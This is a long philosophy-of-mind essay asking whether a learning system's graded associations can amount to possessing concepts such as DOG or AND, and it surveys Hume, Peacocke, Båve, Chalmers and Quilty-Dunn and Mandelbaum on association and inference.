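# Whether a learning system's graded associations can count as possessing a concept

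## What is it to have a concept, and what does ease of moving between thoughts mean?

Concepts are the components of thoughts. A person who thinks that dogs bark uses the concepts of dogs and barking, and can use the concept of dogs again in thinking that dogs bite or that the neighbours have no dog. Philosophers of mind disagree about what it takes to have a concept. Some say it takes, at least in part, a readiness to move from certain thoughts to others, such as from the thought that something is a dog to the thought that it is an animal. Learning by association poses a difficulty for this view. Artificial neural networks and animals in conditioning experiments acquire links of varying strength between their internal states, and they too move readily from one state to the next. If readiness is what matters, they may have concepts on the same terms as people.

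A child who thinks that dogs are animals sees a spaniel, thinks that it is a dog, and goes straight on to think that it is an animal. A learning system might have a "dog" state, which dogs and pictures of dogs reliably trigger, and an "animal" state, which animals of every kind trigger. After enough training, the "dog" state triggers the "animal" state directly. The system may well be more dependable than the child, who gets tired and distracted, but this leaves open whether it lacks anything the child has.

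One thing the system may lack is sensitivity to the structure of thoughts. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, discusses the parallel step from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal". A thinker can take that step out of habit, with no further premise in mind, but the habit applies to the whole thought, so a thinker who starts from "x is not a whale" does not move on to "x is a mammal". Nothing in the description of the system would produce this difference. An old objection to associationism, the family of theories that explain thinking by learned links, concerns the same gap. *Associationist Theories of Thought*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that thinking of birds and then of flying, however regularly, does not attribute flying to birds, as thinking that birds fly does. A more elaborate system might close the gap, so the objection counts against this system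 but does not yet rule out every associative one.

The child may also differ from the system in ways unrelated to structure. Perhaps the child has some sense that being an animal follows from being a dog, while the system merely ends up in its "animal" state. Nobody has yet explained why the "dog" state is about dogs rather than fur, barking, or a certain outline. On some views, a system could lack all of this and still think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if large language models (the neural networks behind chatbots) think at all, they probably do so only by association.

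### Concepts and their possession

Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals, so DOG is the concept and "dog" is the English word. To possess DOG is to be able to have thoughts of which DOG is a component. A person keeps this ability while asleep or thinking about something else. Seeing dogs is not enough to possess DOG. In an example from Laurence and Margolis (2012), *The Scope of the Conceptual*, a dog may see a mobile phone much as its owner does, but it is doubtful that the dog has MOBILE PHONE. Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, holds that having DOG is being able to think about dogs "as such". He includes "as such" because a person can think about dogs without having DOG. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, for example, anyone who thinks about Granny's favourite animals is thinking about dogs, even if they lack DOG.

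Philosophers have no agreed test for who or what possesses a concept. Laurence and Margolis find one point of consensus, that the components of an ordinary adult's conscious beliefs are concepts. An adult who thinks that the left front tyre needs air has the concepts LEFT, FRONT and TYRE. Beyond such cases, philosophers use many different criteria, and they still disagree about animals and children too young to speak. A child who can say that dogs are animals is close to the agreed cases, unlike a pigeon that has learned to peck at photographs of dogs.

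The content of a thought or a concept is what it is about. A thought's content determines the conditions under which the thought is true, and a concept's content determines what the concept applies to. DOG applies to dogs and not to foxes, so a walker who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk thinks something false. Content differs from the information a thinker has about dogs, such as that they bark, what a typical one looks like, and which breeds bite. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves the word "conceptions" for that information. A vet and a toddler can both have the concept DOG even if their conceptions overlap very little. Much of the disagreement about possessing concepts is over whether the step from DOG to ANIMAL is part of having the concept DOG or just something most people know about dogs.

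The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main philosophical views of what a concept is. Most cognitive scientists, and many philosophers, take concepts to be mental representations that combine into thoughts much as words combine into sentences. This helps to explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. Michael Dummett and others take concepts to be abilities. On their view, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about cats. Dummett doubted that mental representations explain anything, because what gives them their significance would itself need explaining. Christopher Peacocke and others take concepts to be abstract objects, meanings that many people can grasp. GEORGE ORWELL and ERIC BLAIR count as two such meanings, though they refer to one man, because it can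 be news to someone that Orwell is Blair but not that Orwell is Orwell. Peacocke distinguishes concepts by their possession conditions, which state what a thinker must do or be disposed to do in order to have them.

Each answer leads to a slightly different question about the associative system: whether it contains a representation of the right type, whether it has the right abilities, or whether it meets the possession condition. Readiness to make transitions fits most naturally with abilities and possession conditions. But someone who thinks concepts are mental representations can also use it, by holding that a representation is an instance of DOG because of the transitions it takes part in.

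### Transitions, associations and inferences

A transition is any change from one mental or internal state to another, whether or not the step is reasonable. For example, the smell of burning makes somebody think of toast, or one pattern of activity in a network is followed by another.

An association is a learned link by which one state tends to bring on another, because the two occurred together or because reward strengthened the link. In the stock example, the thought of salt brings on the thought of pepper. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, it does so directly, without the help of any other psychological state, such as a rule for moving from one thought to the other. Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell when they were given meat powder, and came to salivate at the bell alone.

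On the simplest account, the strength of an association depends on how often the two things have gone together, and it can differ between the two directions. Someone who links toucans only with green, but green also with grass, tea and moss, will pass more quickly from TOUCAN to GREEN than from GREEN to TOUCAN. Psychologists look for such links by asking people to decide whether a string of letters is a word. If a person who has just read "mouse" recognises "cursor" sooner than "toaster", they conclude that thinking of MOUSE made it easier to move to CURSOR.

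An inference is a transition in which the thinker draws a conclusion from premises. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. They conclude that the streets are wet and choose their shoes accordingly. Boghossian describes this inference as quick, relatively automatic and requiring little attention, but still as something the person does. Quickness therefore doesn't distinguish inferences from associations. Philosophers disagree about what does, and about what "drawing" a conclusion involves beyond one state causing another.

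### Four readings of "ease"

To call a transition easy may mean that it is probable. On this reading, if the "animal" state follows the "dog" state 95 times out of 100, the strength of the transition is 0.95, the probability of "animal" given "dog". In a neural network, the most readily available number is the weight of a connection, which determines how much activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in another. A weight is different from the probability of a whole transition, which depends on many weights and on whatever else is active.

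Ease may also mean speed, measurable in milliseconds, or immediacy, the absence of any step in between. It may also mean felt compulsion, where it seems to the thinker that the conclusion has to be true given the premises. In *Inferential Seemings*, Chudnoff describes a case where this feeling is missing, in which a reader accepts each line of an argument but fails to see how the conclusion follows. Peacocke calls a transition "primitively compelling" when a thinker finds it compelling without deriving it from anything else, which combines felt compulsion with a kind of immediacy.

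In everyday thinking the four tend to go together, but some cases in mental arithmetic separate them. Children at first work out single-digit multiplications by various techniques, and with practice they come to retrieve the answers from memory. *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?* gives the usual explanation, which is that a network of associations now links each problem to its answer. In *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, the median time for a correct answer was 1.83 seconds when children retrieved a product and 7.98 seconds when they worked it out. An adult who passes from "seven times eight" to "fifty-six" makes a fast and perhaps immediate transition, but originally had to calculate the answer. A theory that asks for transitions the thinker does not derive from anything else therefore has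 to say whether it excludes only transitions derived now or also those first learned by derivation.

Speed is also poor proof of immediacy, because a transition between thoughts can be fast, and seem immediate to the person who makes it, while still involving hidden steps. Groen and Parkman, whose work *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts, found that the time first graders need for a small addition rises by about 410 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number, which is consistent with counting up from the larger number. In adults the rise was only 20 milliseconds per unit. Groen and Parkman thought this too short for a counting step and concluded that adults retrieve the answer directly. But Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the possibility that adults still count, using a procedure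 that practice has made automatic and very fast. Asking people does not settle the matter either. Most children over ten report that they simply remember such answers, but *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* raises the possibility that their silent counting has turned into a rapid scan.

A transition between thoughts can be strong without feeling compelling. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) describes a gloomy character who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The transition is as probable as it can be, and it could also be fast and immediate, yet the thought about suffering does not seem to him to follow from the thought about fun. Shea takes from Dummett a case in which the transition is also valid. Teachers have drilled a student to write down the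 next line of a proof, and the student does so without fail but may have no idea why the line follows.

Felt compulsion is partly tied to the rest, however. If a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people think at once that the ball costs ten cents. (It costs five; at ten cents the pair would come to $1.20.) In the experiments on reasoning that Shea reviews, the more fluently a first answer comes, the more right it feels and the less people go on to reflect. Logical form also matters. Suppose people learn that a card has a red lower half if its upper half is green. They move smoothly from "the upper half is green" to "the lower half is red". The step from "the lower half isn't red" to "the upper half isn't green" is equally valid, but most people take it more slowly and with less confidence. Shea proposes that the step itself comes with a stronger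 or weaker feeling of reliability. That remains a hypothesis, since the experiments mostly measured confidence in conclusions. If it is right, felt compulsion comes in degrees, as strength and speed do.

The comparison between the child and the system depends a good deal on which reading of "ease" we choose. An experimenter can in principle establish how probable, fast and direct a transition is in a pigeon or a network without first deciding whether either feels anything, but can't establish felt compulsion without deciding that.

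### Evidence, constitution and content

People who connect ease with concepts may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that ease is evidence of having a concept. A teacher who hears a child go without hesitation from "it's a dog" to "so it's an animal" has some reason to believe that the child has DOG. Similarly, Fodor remarks that psychologists routinely test whether a creature has a concept by seeing whether it can tell things that fall under the concept from things that don't. Such evidence can mislead in both directions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people classify untypical examples more slowly and less accurately, and we don't conclude that an adult lacks BIRD because they hesitate briefly over a penguin.

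A much bolder claim is that ease constitutes possession, so that being ready to make certain transitions is all or part of having the concept. Fodor attributes a view of this kind to most twentieth-century philosophers of mind and language, and he rejects it entirely. In the view he describes, having a concept consists of the capacity to infer and the capacity to sort. A different claim is that ease fixes content, so that the transitions a thinker is ready to make determine what the concept applies to, such as dogs and not wolves or furry things in general.

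One can accept that moving easily between thoughts is evidence of having a concept, but deny that having the concept consists in this ease or that the ease determines what the concept applies to. Suppose a patient wrongly believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles. The patient moves easily from "I have arthritis" to "I have a painful illness", and just as easily to "it may spread to my thigh". A doctor who hears this has good evidence that the patient has the concept ARTHRITIS. But the doctor need not think that having the concept consists in a readiness to take those steps. Once the doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, the patient will stop inferring that it may spread to the thigh, and both will say that the patient has learned something about arthritis, not that the patient has exchanged one concept for another. Nor need the doctor think that the easy steps determine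 what the concept applies to. If they did, the patient's concept might apply to a wider ailment that includes thigh pain, and the patient would not have been mistaken.

One can also accept the claim about constitution without accepting the claim about content. A philosopher might hold that nobody has the concept DOG unless they are ready to move from DOG to ANIMAL, but that the concept applies to dogs because of the thinker's past or present causal contact with them.

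How strongly easy transitions support the view that the associative system has the concept depends on which claim about ease we accept. If ease is only evidence of possession, learning how the system acquired its easy transitions can cancel that evidence, as when a teacher discovers that a pupil memorized the answers. If ease is one necessary part of possession, the system has met one requirement and may fail others. Only the claim that ease of the right kind is sufficient implies that the system has the concept as soon as it makes the transition.

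## Which theories make possession depend on easy transitions?

Philosophers who connect concepts with easy transitions disagree about which transitions matter and what makes them easy. David Hume, writing in 1739, considered how a word calls up the idea of one thing and leaves us ready to think of others like it. Christopher Peacocke and Arvid Båve focus on a few simple inferences, such as the step from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". A wider group of philosophers counts almost everything a thinker does with a concept, including recognising a dog and deciding to walk it.

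### Hume: a word and a custom

Hume's general ideas are the nearest thing in his philosophy to concepts like DOG and TRIANGLE. He thought that all ideas are faint copies of sensations and feelings, which makes it hard to see how any idea could be general. John Locke's answer, as Mattey summarises it in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, was that we form the general idea of a horse by starting with ideas of particular horses, such as Bucephalus, and leaving out whatever they do not have in common. Hume agreed with George Berkeley that nobody can do this. In *Of abstract ideas*, he argues that nobody can think of a line without giving it a definite length, because the length is not separate from the line. Likewise, anyone who thinks of a triangle thinks of one with particular sides and angles.

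According to Hume, people can think about triangles in general because they notice a resemblance among the triangles they often meet and call them all by one name. Once this has become a habit, or "custom", hearing the name brings one triangle to mind in full detail. It can't bring them all to mind, but it revives the custom, which leaves the hearer "in a readiness to survey any of them" as the need arises. The other triangles are present to the mind "only in power".

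The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* illustrates this with someone who hears the word "dog" and pictures Fido. On its own, the picture would represent only Fido. But the person also associates the word with Spot, Rover and other dogs, so the picture of Fido can act as a proxy for them.

In Hume's own example, the habit of readily recalling other images supplies counterexamples when a speaker needs them, not just similar images. Someone hears "triangle", pictures an equilateral one, and says that the three angles of a triangle are equal to each other. This is true of the pictured triangle, but triangles with unequal angles immediately "crowd in upon us", and the speaker sees the mistake.

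Hume adds that one image can serve for several words. An equilateral triangle an inch high can serve for "figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle", and a practised speaker will not confuse them, because each word revives its own habit. A person who pictures this triangle and says "all figures have three sides" will soon think of a counterexample, such as a square, but no counterexample will come to mind if they say "all triangles have three sides". Since the image is the same both times, the difference between thinking about figures and thinking about triangles must lie in what the person is ready to think of next.

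The transitions that count for Hume lead from a word to an individual, and from there to other individuals of the same kind. A child's image of a spaniel could serve for both "dog" and "animal", but "animal" would also make the child ready to think of cats and cows. Hume doesn't require a separate step from DOG to ANIMAL.

Hume uses several of the readings of ease. In *Of the connexion or association of ideas*, he names three relations that lead the mind from one idea to another: resemblance, nearness in time or place, and cause and effect. He calls their influence "a gentle force, which commonly prevails", so an association makes a transition probable without guaranteeing it. The influence also comes in degrees, because each intermediate step between two things weakens the link. For example, fourth cousins are less closely connected than brothers.

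Hume illustrates how immediate a transition can be in *Of the causes of belief*, with a traveller who stops on reaching a river. The traveller's thought passes from water to sinking, and from sinking to suffocating, without a moment's delay and without recalling anyone who drowned. Hume says in *Of personal identity* that the "very essence" of the three relations is to produce "an easy transition of ideas". He is explaining there why people take a changing thing, including their own mind, to be the same thing throughout. Their thought passes along its successive states so smoothly that they scarcely notice the change. This smoothness is a feeling of a sort, but it differs from felt compulsion, because a thinker who feels compelled to accept a conclusion is aware of the step to it, whereas Hume's thinker is hardly aware of having taken one.

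An easy transition need not lead to belief either. When Hume is two hundred leagues from home, thinking of something in the neighbourhood readily brings his friends and family to mind, but the transition does not make those ideas any livelier. Belief, on his account, is a lively idea connected with a present perception or feeling, so without one the habitual transition produces no belief.

Hume's account of general ideas is weakest in explaining how the right example comes to mind when it is needed. When a speaker says something false about triangles, the habit has to produce a triangle that contradicts it. If only the strength of past associations mattered, the word "triangle" should bring up the most familiar triangles, whether or not they were relevant. Hume compares the habit to that of a person who has learned some verses by heart, cannot recall them, and then remembers them all on hearing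 the first word. But verses come back in a fixed order, so the comparison doesn't explain how the habit produces a counterexample that suits the argument. Hume admits that he cannot explain this, and calls the ability "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

He also accepts that the habit sometimes fails, mostly with complicated ideas, and blames such failures for much bad reasoning. He does not say how often it could fail before a person no longer had the general idea.

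### Peacocke: inferences a thinker finds compelling

Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) puts the requirement in the form of an explicit condition. His guiding principle, which Fodor quotes in a review of the book, the London Review of Books' *Unpacking a dog*, is that there is nothing more to a concept than a correct account of grasping it determines. To say what AND is, one therefore says what a thinker must do to possess it. Peacocke's condition is that conjunction is the concept C for which a thinker must find transitions of the following forms primitively compelling, and must find them so because they have these forms:

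- from p and q, held as two separate thoughts, to the single thought p C q
- from p C q to p
- from p C q to q

Logicians call the first of these the introduction rule for "and", because the concept appears only in the conclusion, and the other two the elimination rules. Someone who believes that the shop is shut, and also believes that it is raining, can infer that the shop is shut and it is raining. From that thought they can infer either half. Peacocke writes C, rather than "and", so that his statement of what the thinker must do does not mention the concept he is trying to identify.

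Båve (2019), in *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions*, quotes Peacocke's three conditions for finding a transition "primitively compelling". The first is that the thinker finds the transition compelling, which excludes a student drilled to write down the next line of a proof without seeing why it follows. The second is that this is not because the thinker has inferred it from other premises or principles. A student who accepted the step from "p and q" to p only after working through a truth table for "p and q" would find the step compelling, but not primitively so.

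Finally, a thinker can possess the concept without treating the correctness of the transition as depending on anything else. Someone may make the transition from "this is gold" to "this has atomic number 79" without hesitation, but they treat it as correct only if the chemists are right. Nobody needs to treat the transition from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet" as depending on further facts.

The requirement about form excludes a thinker who has merely got used to certain sentences. Suppose a child always goes from "salt and pepper are on the table" to "salt is on the table", but doesn't know what to infer from "the bus is late and Anna is cross". The child finds the first step compelling because it is about salt and pepper. Peacocke requires the thinker to find such steps compelling whatever the two halves are about.

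Peacocke makes possession depend mainly on felt compulsion, together with a kind of immediacy. How long the inference takes doesn't matter. Very few transitions count toward possession, and Trafford (2013) explains in *Inference and Rational Commitment* how Peacocke selects them. If a thinker could have the concept and still rationally withhold a judgment in given circumstances, willingness to make that judgment in those circumstances is not part of the possession condition.

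This test gives no clear result for the step from DOG to ANIMAL. Someone who has read that the dogs in the park are really machines may reasonably hesitate to conclude that they are animals. If this person is still thinking of them as dogs, the step to ANIMAL isn't part of possessing DOG, however easy it is for the rest of us. If the person should instead conclude that there are no dogs in the park, the step may pass the test. We are much less sure about such cases than about "and". *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke*, a critical article, goes further and describes the distinction between constitutive transitions and those that depend on factual beliefs as dubious.

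Peacocke requires more than compulsion, because some sets of rules do not define a concept. Trafford recounts the standard example, Arthur Prior's invented word "tonk". Its introduction rule allows the step from a to "a tonk b", and its elimination rule allows the step from "a tonk b" to b. Anyone who followed both rules could infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white".

Peacocke excludes "tonk" by requiring that the transitions never lead from truths to a falsehood. The transitions for AND meet this requirement if "p and q" is true when p and q are both true, and false otherwise. No assignment of truth values can make the transitions for "tonk" meet it. If a is true and b is false, the introduction rule requires "a tonk b" to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false. A thinker could find both steps irresistible and still not possess any concept by making them.

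Trafford objects that this requirement excludes too much. The obvious rules for "true" let us move from a claim to the claim that it is true, and back. In classical logic, applying them to the sentence "This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction, so no assignment of truth conditions can make them all preserve truth. By Peacocke's standard there would then be no concept TRUE, just as there is none for "tonk", though people plainly do think that some things are true. Peacocke could answer that the obvious rules are not the real possession condition for TRUE. He would then need a way to find the real one, and asking which transitions thinkers find compelling would not be enough.

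Another objection, from Båve, is that finding a transition compelling, in the most natural sense, means thinking that the transition is compelling, yet a small child can think "Mummy and Daddy are here" without having any thoughts about transitions. Peacocke may mean something simpler, but Båve says he would then need to explain what it is. Peacocke later gave truth and reference a deeper role in explaining concept possession in *Truly Understood*, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

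### Båve: what the thinker would infer

Båve keeps Peacocke's two kinds of inference and drops the attitude towards them. He asks instead what the thinker would do in certain circumstances. On his definition, which he labels (D), a thinker possesses AND just in case there is some concept c that meets two conditions for all propositions p and q:

1. If the thinker considered inferring p (or q) from "p c q" for an appropriate time, with no motivating reason against it, the thinker would immediately infer it.
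2. If the thinker considered inferring "p c q" from p and q for an appropriate time, with no motivating reason against it, the thinker would immediately infer it.

Both conditions are counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something else were so. Båve prefers counterfactuals to claims about dispositions because philosophers disagree so much about what dispositions are. Like Peacocke, he does not mention AND in the conditions, which mention only a concept c that the thinker uses in a certain way.

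Båve uses "infer" for a mental event that may produce a new belief, strengthen an old one, or lead from one supposition to another. He leaves open whether inferences are always conscious or voluntary. An inference is immediate if it isn't based on other beliefs. Båve doesn't count the adult's direct transition from "seven times eight" to "fifty-six" as immediate if it is a shortcut for earlier calculations and causally depends on them, so whether a transition is immediate depends partly on its history.

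Båve treats speed separately, by requiring that the thinker draw the inference within an "appropriate time". This time must not be too short, since a thinker who has considered an inference for only a nanosecond, or who was interrupted by the telephone, may have had no chance to draw it. It also can't be too long, because someone who had to stare at "it is cold and wet" for an hour before concluding that it is wet would not have the concept. Båve accepts that both limits are vague.

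#### Errors and unfinished inferences

Older accounts of this kind required too much. In the version that Saul Kripke made famous by attacking it, a person means addition by "+" if they are disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. But people make mistakes in adding, and some numbers are too large for anyone to grasp. Båve thinks that these objections refute the account and that it was a poor one to begin with. A child can know what adding is and still be very bad at sums. The remedy is to require only inferences so simple that people don't get them wrong the way they get sums wrong.

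(D) is also easier to defend because only a failure to infer can count against it. Trafford cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, and takes this as a systematic failure to follow the elimination rule. That seems too quick, because someone who thinks Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller may still, on learning that she is both, immediately conclude that she is a bank teller. Båve can allow any amount of bad reasoning with "and" as long as the thinker also makes the good inferences.

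This tolerance lets someone satisfy (D) with a concept that is not much like AND. For example, a person could make all of Båve's inferences with a concept c, but also go from p alone to "p c q", for any q. Båve mentions a stricter version of the definition that would exclude this case by adding that the thinker must not be disposed to follow any other rule with c.

The requirement that the thinker consider the inference allows for the limits of human minds. Considering an inference is close to entertaining its premises and conclusion, so nobody can consider one whose premises are too long to hold in mind. A person who fails to draw such an inference is therefore not a counterexample to the definition. Båve's other reason for the requirement is that people do not constantly draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe. Something has to prompt an inference, usually an interest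 in the conclusion. He calls this part of the definition tentative and does not say exactly what considering involves, but he insists that small children must be able to do it, so it can't require thoughts about propositions.

#### Reasons, tiredness and faulty neurons

A motivating reason is a consideration that actually moves someone, whether or not it is a good one. A logician might stop inferring p from "p and q" after adopting an eccentric theory on which that inference is unreliable. We would still say that the logician has the concept AND, and (D) gives the same result, because the theory gives the logician a motivating reason against the inference. The same applies to someone who gives up a premise because they find the conclusion incredible, and to someone who distrusts their own reasoning because they have been drinking.

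Båve argues that it would be a mistake to require good reasons for holding back. Ralph Wedgwood's account requires them, so on his account a person who holds back for a bad reason does not have the concept. The eccentric logician would then lack the concept AND merely because the logician's own theory was wrong.

Båve argues that the precondition does not let OR satisfy condition 1 trivially, even though there is always a good reason not to infer p from "p or q". Most people have never thought about this reason, so it does not motivate them. For someone it does motivate, the counterfactual concerns what they would infer without it.

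Båve gives three possible answers about tiredness and confusion. The inferences may be so simple that anyone awake enough to consider them can draw them. Tired people may often fail to consider inferences, in which case (D) does not require them to draw any. Or tiredness may partly consist in the brain failing more often than usual. Båve relies most on the first answer when he says that the definition has no psychological exceptions, but it is a psychological claim and he offers no experiments to support it.

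The remaining case is a purely physical failure, in which a neuron does not fire and a person who has considered the inference and has no reason against it still doesn't draw it. Båve sees that adding a condition that the brain be working properly would make the definition empty, because working properly here just means drawing these inferences.

Båve therefore weakens the requirement in his final version. A thinker possesses AND at a given time if that time falls within a sufficiently long interval during which the two conditions hold sufficiently often, so a momentary fault or fluke does not change whether someone has the concept. Båve gives no figure for "sufficiently often". He thinks possession itself is vague in this way, so there may be no fact about whether some people with damaged brains have AND.

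"Sufficiently often" refers to the share of the time during which the thinker would draw the inference if they considered it and had no reason not to. This is something like strength, but it differs from the strength of an association as psychologists measure it. A person might think "it is cold and wet" a hundred times and never infer "it is wet", because nothing made them consider it, yet still meet the condition throughout.

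Båve's account also needs its two preconditions. If it relied on frequency alone, the eccentric logician, who never draws the inference, would not count as having the concept. Neither would anyone else, since most of the time people are not considering any particular inference. So it matters why a transition does not happen. A thinker can keep the concept even if a belief blocks the transition for a lifetime, but would lose it if a neural fault blocked the transition often enough.

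### Wider conceptual roles

Two or three inferences are plausibly enough for possessing AND. It is harder to say what possessing DOG or HAMMER requires. Båve suggests that possessing HORSE might consist in being ready to judge "that is a horse" when one sees something within a certain range of appearances. For HAMMER, he expects a cluster of dispositions, some concerned with a hammer's shape and others with its use.

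Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and Paul Horwich belong to a tradition that takes more kinds of transition into account. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, traces it to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and classifies its varieties. Philosophers often reserve "inference" for transitions between judgments or beliefs, but Chalmers also uses it for transitions from a perception to a belief, or from a belief and a desire to an intention. Suppose someone sees a dog in the rain, comes to believe that a dog is getting wet, wants it to be dry, and decides to let it in. All of these transitions are part of the role of DOG in that person's thinking.

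Holists say the role includes everything the person is ready to do with the concept. The vet and the toddler then have different concepts of dogs, since the vet goes from "this dog has eaten chocolate" to "this dog needs treatment" and the toddler does not. Chalmers prefers what he calls a molecular view, on which only a privileged part of the role matters. That allows the vet and the toddler to share a concept, but someone has to specify the privileged part, which Peacocke's test was meant to identify.

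Theories also differ over how much the role includes. On a narrow, or "short-armed", view, it includes only connections between mental states, so it can begin with the experience of seeing a dog but not with the dog itself. On a wide, or "long-armed", view, it also includes causal connections between the mind and the world. Harman favours a wide role and Block a narrow one. Suppose two children have exactly parallel thoughts and experiences, but one grew up among dogs and the other among robots that look just like them. DOG has the same role for both children on the narrow view but a different role for each on the wide view, even though every transition is as easy for one child as for the other.

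Philosophers also disagree about whether a concept's role consists of the inferences people are actually disposed to make or those they ought to make. A gambler who has seen red come up five times may conclude, quickly and with complete conviction, that black is now more likely. If all actual dispositions count, this transition is part of the role that PROBABILITY has for the gambler. If only correct inferences count, the role excludes this transition and includes some inferences that the gambler finds slow and difficult. A norm of inference is no stronger or weaker for being easy to follow, so the more a theory relies on norms, as Robert Brandom's does, the less ease matters to possession.

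Carnap's own method falls somewhere between the two. To find out what "horse" means for a speaker, he proposed describing or picturing all sorts of possible animals and asking the speaker whether each is a horse. The speaker's dispositions to answer determine what the word applies to. Chalmers points out that speakers make mistakes, so the method has to idealise a good deal and correct for them. It also assumes that the speaker understands the descriptions and pictures, so it can explain some concepts only with the help of others. The method doesn't favour quick answers, so a verdict the speaker reaches after ten minutes' thought about a strange animal could count for as much as an instant one about a pony.

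These philosophers use conceptual roles for different purposes. Harman and Block treat conceptual role and truth conditions as two kinds of content, and neither they nor Horwich try to derive truth conditions from roles. Peacocke does, using the inferences that give a thinker the concept AND to settle when "p and q" is true. Someone could therefore accept much of what Harman or Block says about roles without believing that readiness to make transitions determines what the concept DOG applies to.

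### What the accounts share

On all these accounts except a purely normative one, a person can have a concept while not using it, because having it depends on what they would go on to think. Hume's other triangles are present "only in power", and Båve's thinker need not be drawing any inference at the moment. None of these accounts requires a definition, or requires the thinker to state a rule. Fodor rejects this approach because he holds that the concepts people have depend on what they can think about, not on what they know how to do.

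Hume differs from the others over what kind of transition possession requires. Peacocke and Båve start with inferences, so a mere association from "p and q" to p would not satisfy them, however dependable it was. Philosophers who use "inference" as broadly as Chalmers does can count more transitions as inferences, but they too need to explain which transitions are not. Hume does not need this distinction, because his transitions are associations. He even thinks that custom takes us from one idea to the other when we reason from a cause to its effect, as the traveller does at the river. He does require that the ideas be copies of earlier experience, and that a word have the right habit attached to it. But he could not object to a learning system merely because its transitions are associative, whereas Peacocke and Båve would first have to know whether any of them are inferences.

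## Is following an association the same as drawing an inference?

Since Peacocke and Båve require inferences, a system that only follows associations can meet their conditions only if following an association can be a way of drawing an inference. In clear cases the two look different. The thought of salt brings on the thought of pepper, but nobody concludes anything from it. As Shea points out, a cook whose recipe calls for salt does not go on to add pepper. By contrast, someone who goes from "it is raining and cold" to "it is raining" has reached a conclusion that must be true if the premise is.

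Whole thoughts can become associated, just as single concepts can. A person might hear "it is raining and cold" followed by "it is raining" so often that the first sentence calls up the second, as "salt" calls up "pepper". This person has the same two thoughts, in the same order, as someone who infers the second from the first, and may be just as quick. Any difference between them must lie in how the first thought leads to the second.

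### Rules that depend on logical form

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, look for the difference in the architecture of the mind, meaning the way it processes thoughts in general, as opposed to the particular things it believes. On their account, a transition from state A to state B is inferential if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B have a structure like that of a sentence, with definite parts.
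2. A rule built into the architecture leads from A to B because of how their parts are put together, whatever the parts are about. (Logical words such as "if" and "not" are an exception, since the rule has to be sensitive to them.)
3. No other factor is responsible for the transition.

Suppose the mind has a rule that leads from "X is an A N" to "X is an N", where A is an adjective and N is a noun. Someone who thinks "Bertha is a brown cow" will then think "Bertha is a cow", even if they have never heard of Bertha. A similar rule for "and" would lead from "it is raining and cold" to "it is raining", and from "the bus is late and Anna is cross" to "the bus is late". No rule of this type leads from SALT to PEPPER, because nothing in the structure of SALT connects it to PEPPER.

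On this account, transitions between images, such as those in Hume's theory, would not be inferences, because pictures lack the required structure. A sentence has a correct division into words and phrases, but any piece of a picture of a banana is a picture of some piece of the banana.

The thinker need not know or represent the rule. A rule is built into a system if, without interference from things like limited memory or neural damage, the system would always move from states that fit the rule's first half to states that fit its second half. Like Båve's definition, this is a claim about what would happen, so the strength of a transition is a poor guide to whether the rule is built in. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind could have a rule but, because of persistent errors, follow it only a small percentage of the time. A mind could also make a transition very dependably without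 having the rule.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum disagree with Båve about what can stop an inference. Båve's eccentric logician refrains from inferring p from "p and q" because of a theory. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that no belief or desire can interrupt a built-in rule. They imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p then q" and p to q. This logician still arrives at the conclusion whenever the premises come to mind, despite disapproving of the step.

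Their account has the awkward result that the step from DOG to ANIMAL may not count as an inference. No rule of logical form leads from "X is a dog" to "X is an animal", since the same rule would lead from "X is a dog" to "X is a teapot". They hold that the parallel step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that whatever is red is coloured, and is otherwise an association. They add that an often-repeated inference may turn into an association and still feel like an inference. So a child who once reasoned that a spaniel must be an animal, and now thinks so at once, may no longer be inferring it.

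Shea would not accept that every step in thought must be either an association or an inference. The habitual step from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal" needs no further premise, yet we don't take it when the first thought is "x is not a whale". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have to say either that the step uses a hidden premise or that an association can be sensitive to "not".

### Evidence that people follow such rules automatically

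Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that some fast, automatic transitions follow built-in rules rather than associations. Their most direct evidence comes from *Deduction without awareness* (Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues, 2012). Participants saw a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" for two and a half seconds. A second premise, such as "there is a 3", then appeared for 50 milliseconds between two masking patterns, too briefly for people to notice it. Participants then had to say whether a number shown next was odd or even. They answered faster when that number followed by modus ponens, here 8. When the hidden premise was "there is an 8", they were no faster with 3, although they had just read both numbers in the first sentence.

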